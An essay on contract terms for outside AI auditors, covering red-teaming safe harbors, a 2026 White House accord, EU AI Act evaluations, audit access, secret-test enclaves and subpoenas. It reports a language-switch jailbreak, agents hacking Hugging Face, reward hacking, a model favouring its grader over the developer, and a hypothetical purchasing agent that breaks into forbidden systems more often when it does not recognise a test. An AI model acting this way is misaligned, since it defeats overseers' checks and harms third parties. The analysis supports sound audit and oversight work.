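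*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people for good-faith research, including under US laws against hacking and bypassing copyright controls. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts or restrict their use. Both would apply only to researchers who obeyed the law and followed the company's rules for reporting flaws.

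Suppose a student discovers that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison in English but explains it in a less common language. She reports this privately and gives the company time to fix it before she publishes. Under these promises, she could keep her account and the company couldn't sue her. If someone later used the flaw to poison a relative, the family could still subpoena her notes. She could ask a court to weigh her interests, as the First Circuit did for the two professors in the browser case, but the company's promises would not help her resist the subpoena, nor would they bind prosecutors.

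The obvious objection is that criminals would also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that a company could judge people afterwards by what they did, and that someone who never reported a flaw they found would get no protection. They admit that account suspensions are harder to handle this way, because a company has to act before it knows who is honest. They suggest that independent reviewers could approve researchers in advance or hear appeals. The current rules also deter honest researchers more than criminals, who don't care about terms of service.

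By 2024, some companies offered part of the proposed protection. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, and Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported what they found. Anthropic and Meta protected some conventional security research but reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers whose findings embarrassed either company couldn't rely much on that protection.

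In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, though companies may have changed their terms since. Several of the proposal's authors also wrote this brief. In its pilot agreements, Anthropic promised three teams that they could publish unwelcome findings, but a safe harbor would have to cover people the company had never met.

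## Auditors under the White House accord and the terms they need

Six large AI companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, to check the safety of their models. The promises leave most of the terms open, so each company and its auditor will have to settle by contract what the auditor may see, what it may publish and what it must do if a subpoena arrives.

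### What the six companies promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

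*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to a schedule on December 3. By December 31, each company should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

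A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check it against. An auditor that starts early can point out weak standards, but if it helps write the standards, it will later assess its own work.

The auditor's task also changed. In the September document, it was to assess the company's controls. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls mostly by reading procedures and logs, but monitoring a model's safety requires testing it repeatedly. A company that wants a cheap audit can cite the September wording.

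Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but she is right about these omissions. Published accounts of the two documents also mention no terms on access, confidentiality or publication. Since the auditor reports to the board committee, a company could apparently comply without publishing anything.

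Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which would at least let a company tell the public what kind of audit it bought. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole company as well as its models. The contract and the public report should both name the level.

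An auditor's independence also depends on who pays. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of several companies' models, according to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage has suggested that for larger-scale auditing, companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Under the accord, each company apparently both pays its auditor and chooses it.

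The terms of contracts signed this winter may stay in use for a long time. According to the same newsletter, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries. Whitford (2026), in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, reported in August that other state and federal lawmakers were also proposing outside auditors. By 2028, companies will be able to present the terms they have been using as normal practice.

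### Evaluators under the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets a regulator choose the evaluator. The European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is following the Act when documents alone don't settle the question. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

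Article 78 places a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. It protects trade secrets and explicitly mentions source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article keeps the exception in EU trade-secret law for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, Article 78 took effect in August 2025, and Article 92 and the fines followed in August 2026.

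An expert appointed under Article 92 can rely on legal powers where an auditor under the accord has to negotiate. But the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model, and Article 92 doesn't require a developer to wait for an evaluation before release. Article 78 also imposes only a duty of confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop a US court from ordering the developer to produce the same material.

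The EU also has a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI notes that signatories must ensure qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. A developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about what is adequate, so even a signatory needs a contract that lists what the evaluator will receive.

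### How much access an audit needs

Auditors usually ask for as much access as possible, while developers offer as little as they can. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access matters and whether more data or computing power can replace it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how many of the model's internal layers each probe had access to, how many queries it had and how large it was.

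The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the second, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

For the second and third tasks, each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

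| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes |
| Spotting swapped answers | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.7 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detecting lies | The first visible layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without internal layers, and 0.06 with them |

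The fairness result makes sense because the gap is in the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough queries can measure it. But a swapped answer looks normal from the outside, so a probe using only the model's yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guessing, however many predictions it used.

When detecting lies, the probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one layer. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. A developer that won't show an auditor every layer could therefore offer only the one nearest the output, and the auditor would still detect lies almost as well.

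Neither party should put these exact figures in a contract. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. In the third, the models lied because they were instructed to, and the benefit of full access ranged from 0.08 for one model to 0.21 for another. When Goyal and colleagues tried the lie detectors on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. An auditor with excellent access could still miss a model that deceives people in an unfamiliar way, so auditors shouldn't certify that a model is honest based on such a detector.

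### Keeping the test secret from the developer

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from developers. If a developer learns them, the questions may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident, and the model will then score well without being any safer. An evaluator that sends its questions through the developer's ordinary interface reveals them in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply.

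*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical solution that uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even the company running it can't read the contents. The chips also sign a digital fingerprint of the running software, so each side can check the software before sending anything. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its questions. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code, and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them. The two sides then shut the enclave down.

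Each side may also want to hide some of its code. The proposed solution is to limit the hidden parts to an agreed list of basic operations, such as adding numbers, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, because that code can't copy the questions.

In the summer of 2026, AVERI used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Trask and colleagues know of no earlier use of the method with one organization's secret test and another's proprietary model of this class.

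The pilot fell short of the design in ways that matter for trust. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model from openly available components, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect all the code. Google's own services also verified the software's fingerprint. The design assumes that cheating would require a cloud provider and a chipmaker to conspire, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. Many of the paper's authors work for Google, though they disclose these limits plainly. The test also ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models would need many machines.

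AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. That is reasonable for a trial of a method, but the public can't rely on an audit whose model, questions and results are all secret.

The legal benefit is that neither side gets a copy of the other's secrets. A subpoena could not obtain Gemini's weights from AVERI, because AVERI never had them. It could still obtain AVERI's questions and the model's answers, because an enclave creates no privilege. Brundage and colleagues suggest a simpler way to limit what auditors take away: having an AI summarize documents too sensitive to share. The auditor should choose that AI, since a developer's own model may not summarize the developer's files neutrally.

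### A finding that only white-box access reveals

Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor hired under the accord tests an unreleased AI agent that will do purchasing for businesses. The auditor gives it 1,000 tasks, each with a shortcut through a computer system the agent has been told not to enter. The agent breaks in 4 times. The auditor then finds a pattern of activations that appears when the agent seems to recognize a test. When the auditor suppresses the pattern and reruns the same tasks, the agent breaks in 60 times.

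An auditor who could only send queries would have reported the 4. The 60 may be closer to what would happen when real customers use the agent, but it may also be too high, because suppressing activations can damage a model's judgment in other ways. The contract determines what the auditor can do with this finding.

**Scope of access.** A contract can offer queries only, a fixed list of materials, or something close to an employee's access. The auditor here needed activations and permission to change them, and also needs to know why the agent behaves this way. Three METR researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. The day METR's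 report appeared, OpenAI published its own analysis, which found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model.

Apollo Research, which hopes to do such work itself, wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. It has some evidence that examining only the final version isn't enough. In one of its tests of OpenAI's o3, a later version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

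The best term is a fixed list of access rights, with a right to follow up. The list should include queries, raw reasoning text, and activations that the auditor can read and alter on the developer's servers. It should also guarantee a minimum of computing power, because access is of little use to an auditor who can't run the tests. An auditor who finds a serious problem should be able to see the relevant training records. Here, those records might show that training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by forbidden methods. Employee-like access would reveal more, but it would also expose the developer's legal files and the secrets of unrelated projects.

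**Permitted redactions.** The developer may want to remove the finding from the public report. A contract that lets it redact any non-public information allows this, because everything about an unreleased model is non-public. METR's November assessment of Anthropic lost most of its most informative evidence under a right that broad. A better contract would list the permitted grounds: details of the model's design and training, information that would help an attacker, personal data, other companies' secrets, and privileged documents. It should also bar the developer from redacting a test result merely because it is embarrassing.

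Under those terms, the developer could remove the location of the activation pattern, which others could use to make the agent less careful, but not the figures of 4 and 60. If a precise number would reveal a secret, the developer should have to offer a substitute, such as "more than ten times as often".

When an audit report is redacted, readers need to know how much the missing text matters, as well as that it is missing. The report should mark each redaction where it occurs, give the reason for it and state whether the conclusions depend on the missing text. In this case, the auditor would write that the developer removed the location of the pattern, and that readers can understand the result without it but can't repeat the test.

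The developer's engineers object that the auditor's method impaired the agent, so the figure of 60 is meaningless. They also claim that the figure is a trade secret. A contract should treat these as separate disputes.

The first is about accuracy, and the auditor should make the final decision after hearing from the engineers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. The auditor could, for example, test the engineers' objection by suppressing an unrelated pattern of the same size. If break-ins stay near 4, the objection becomes much weaker, but if they rise to 60 again, the engineers were probably right. The developer can publish a reply if it still disagrees.

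The second dispute is over whether a passage in the report should stay secret, and neither side should decide it alone. No US regulator has the job of settling such disputes, although a regulator would be the natural judge. Courts are too slow, and even the EU's procedure for platform data can take nearly eight months. The two sides should therefore choose a neutral expert before the work starts and require a decision within five working days. The auditor should leave the disputed passage out until the expert decides, because publication can't be undone, but should be free to publish the rest on time.

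**Warnings.** The developer plans to release the agent in April. Suppose it handles 100,000 tasks a month, and one in a hundred offers a tempting way into someone else's system. With 1,000 such tasks a month, the auditor's figures imply between 4 and 60 break-ins. These will very probably harm somebody but probably won't kill anyone.

A clause that allows warnings only to prevent death or serious injury would therefore keep the auditor silent. The federal protection for people who report trade secrets to officials may not help either, because a company that ignores the accord breaks a voluntary promise rather than a law. The auditor might argue that a false public promise of safety deceives consumers, but it shouldn't have to depend on that argument. The contract should also allow warnings to prevent serious damage to property and computer systems. It should let the auditor go to the board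 committee first, and then to a government authority if the committee hasn't acted within a fixed time, perhaps five working days.

### When the FTC asks the auditor

The FTC's recent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI show why the contract needs a term on subpoenas. Stanciuc says third-party AI organizations are next. An auditor that has tested several companies' models is an obvious candidate because it may hold comparable evidence about all of them.

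In consumer-protection cases the FTC normally uses a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Under the FTC Act, the recipient has 20 days, or until the response is due if that is sooner, to ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand, though the agency can allow more time. If the recipient refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. An auditor that takes two weeks to tell its client about the demand has used up most of the time to object.

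A contract could let the auditor comply with a demand for evidence without telling the developer, as accountants may. It could instead require the auditor to notify the developer, or to fight every demand to the end. Developers would like the auditor to fight, but a small nonprofit can't afford long litigation, and an auditor that spends its time keeping evidence from regulators will not look independent.

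The auditor should instead have to give the developer notice within two working days, unless the law forbids it, and hold the documents back until the developer has had a chance to object. The auditor should also make any reasonable objections, for example that a request is too broad. If the developer wants to challenge the request further to protect its secrets, the developer should conduct and pay for that challenge. Once a court orders disclosure, the auditor should comply. Nothing in the contract should stop the auditor from talking to an agency about a danger it is already allowed to report.

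Suppose the FTC writes to the auditor in June 2027, asking for all its evidence of AI agents entering systems without permission. The auditor has tested agents for four companies. It tells each company only about the part of the demand that concerns that company's models, so that none learns what the auditor found at a rival. The purchasing agent's developer has no privilege to claim over the test results, so the FTC will probably get them. The developer can mark its trade secrets, and the Act exempts material obtained this way from freedom-of-information requests. But the FTC may give the material to Congress or use it in a case against the developer.

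### Keeping the evidence and paying for mistakes

The contract must also specify what each party keeps after the audit. If the auditor keeps a copy of the model, it has to protect the weights from theft, and litigants could demand them. Deleting everything protects secrets better, but then nobody can check the auditor's finding.

The developer should keep the exact version that the auditor tested, and the auditor should keep its own tasks, results and notes. Both should record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them. Either can then prove later which version the auditor tested without revealing the weights.

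Keeping a two-terabyte model for three years would cost around $1,440 at a typical cloud storage price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, so storage is not a serious objection. After three years the parties could delete their material, unless one of them expected a lawsuit or an investigation. US courts can punish a party that destroys relevant evidence once it should expect litigation, even if a contract set the deletion date. In the example, the FTC's demand in June would suspend all deletion of material about the agent.

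Penalties are harder to set because the harm from a leak varies. If an employee of the auditor accidentally mentions the agent's name at a conference, the developer may lose nothing, but if someone sells details of how the developer trained it, the loss could exceed everything the auditor owns. US courts enforce an agreed sum for breach if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish, so a contract can't set an enormous fine just to deter leaks.

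A sensible contract would cap the auditor's liability for honest mistakes at an amount the auditor can insure. It would not cap liability for deliberate leaks, and it would let the developer immediately bar the person responsible from its systems. But the developer shouldn't be able to end the whole audit over a minor slip, because it could use that power to stop an unwelcome report.

The developer also needs a reason to keep its promises to the auditor. If it hides the relevant training records, the auditor will struggle to prove any financial loss. The auditor's best remedy is to announce that it cannot give an opinion and explain why, as financial auditors already can. The contract should guarantee that right even if the developer ends the audit early. The right matters more under the accord than in ordinary business, because nobody else will penalize a company that hires an auditor and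 then shows it very little.

### The lawsuit six months later

After the audit, the developer adds a filter that blocks most of the break-ins in its own tests, and releases the agent in April. In September 2027, while working for a customer, the agent breaks into a shipping company's network and cancels hundreds of orders. The shipping company sues the developer and subpoenas the auditor. In the table, the contract has the terms recommended above, and Congress has not created a privilege for audits.

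| Material | Can the shipping company get it? | Can the FTC get it? | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version tested in March | Probably, through an expert working on the developer's servers under a protective order | Probably, if it needs to run its own tests | No |
| The figures of 4 and 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the auditor's report |
| The redacted location of the pattern | Probably, under a protective order | Probably | Only if someone files it in court and the judge doesn't seal it |
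| Training records on the agent's rewards | Probably, from the developer | Probably | Only what the auditor's report describes |
| The auditor's notes of talks with engineers | Perhaps, after a court weighs need against burden | Probably | No |
| The auditor's unused test tasks | Probably not, unless its expert can't do without them | Perhaps, though the auditor can ask to narrow the demand | No |
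| An engineer's email asking counsel whether the company could still release the agent | No | No | No |
| A lawyer's memo on the release that the developer showed the auditor | Probably, unless the lawyer wrote it because of an expected lawsuit | The same | Only if someone files it in court and the judge doesn't seal it |

The contract makes little difference to most of the first two columns. Its limits on redaction determined what the public could read, but a redaction clause doesn't bind a court. If the developer had removed the figure of 60 from the report, the shipping company could still have subpoenaed it. The company might not have known to ask, but a public statement that the developer had redacted an important result would have helped its lawyers work out what to request. A statutory privilege like the one for hospitals' safety reports might keep the auditor's notes from talks with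 engineers out of court, but it shouldn't cover the test results.

The developer can use the audit too, because the report shows that the developer learned of the problem in March and added a filter before release. The shipping company will reply that the developer tested the filter itself and never asked the auditor to repeat the test with the pattern suppressed. Both sides can question the auditor's staff under oath about what they told the developer.

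The preserved model is now the most useful evidence. The shipping company's expert can run the March version with and without the filter, and the developer's expert can try to show that suppressing the pattern made the agent reckless. If the developer had deleted that version, neither expert could do this, and the auditor's files would be the only record of how the agent behaved. The shipping company would then have a much stronger argument for seeing all the files, including the test tasks the auditor had hoped to use on the next model.
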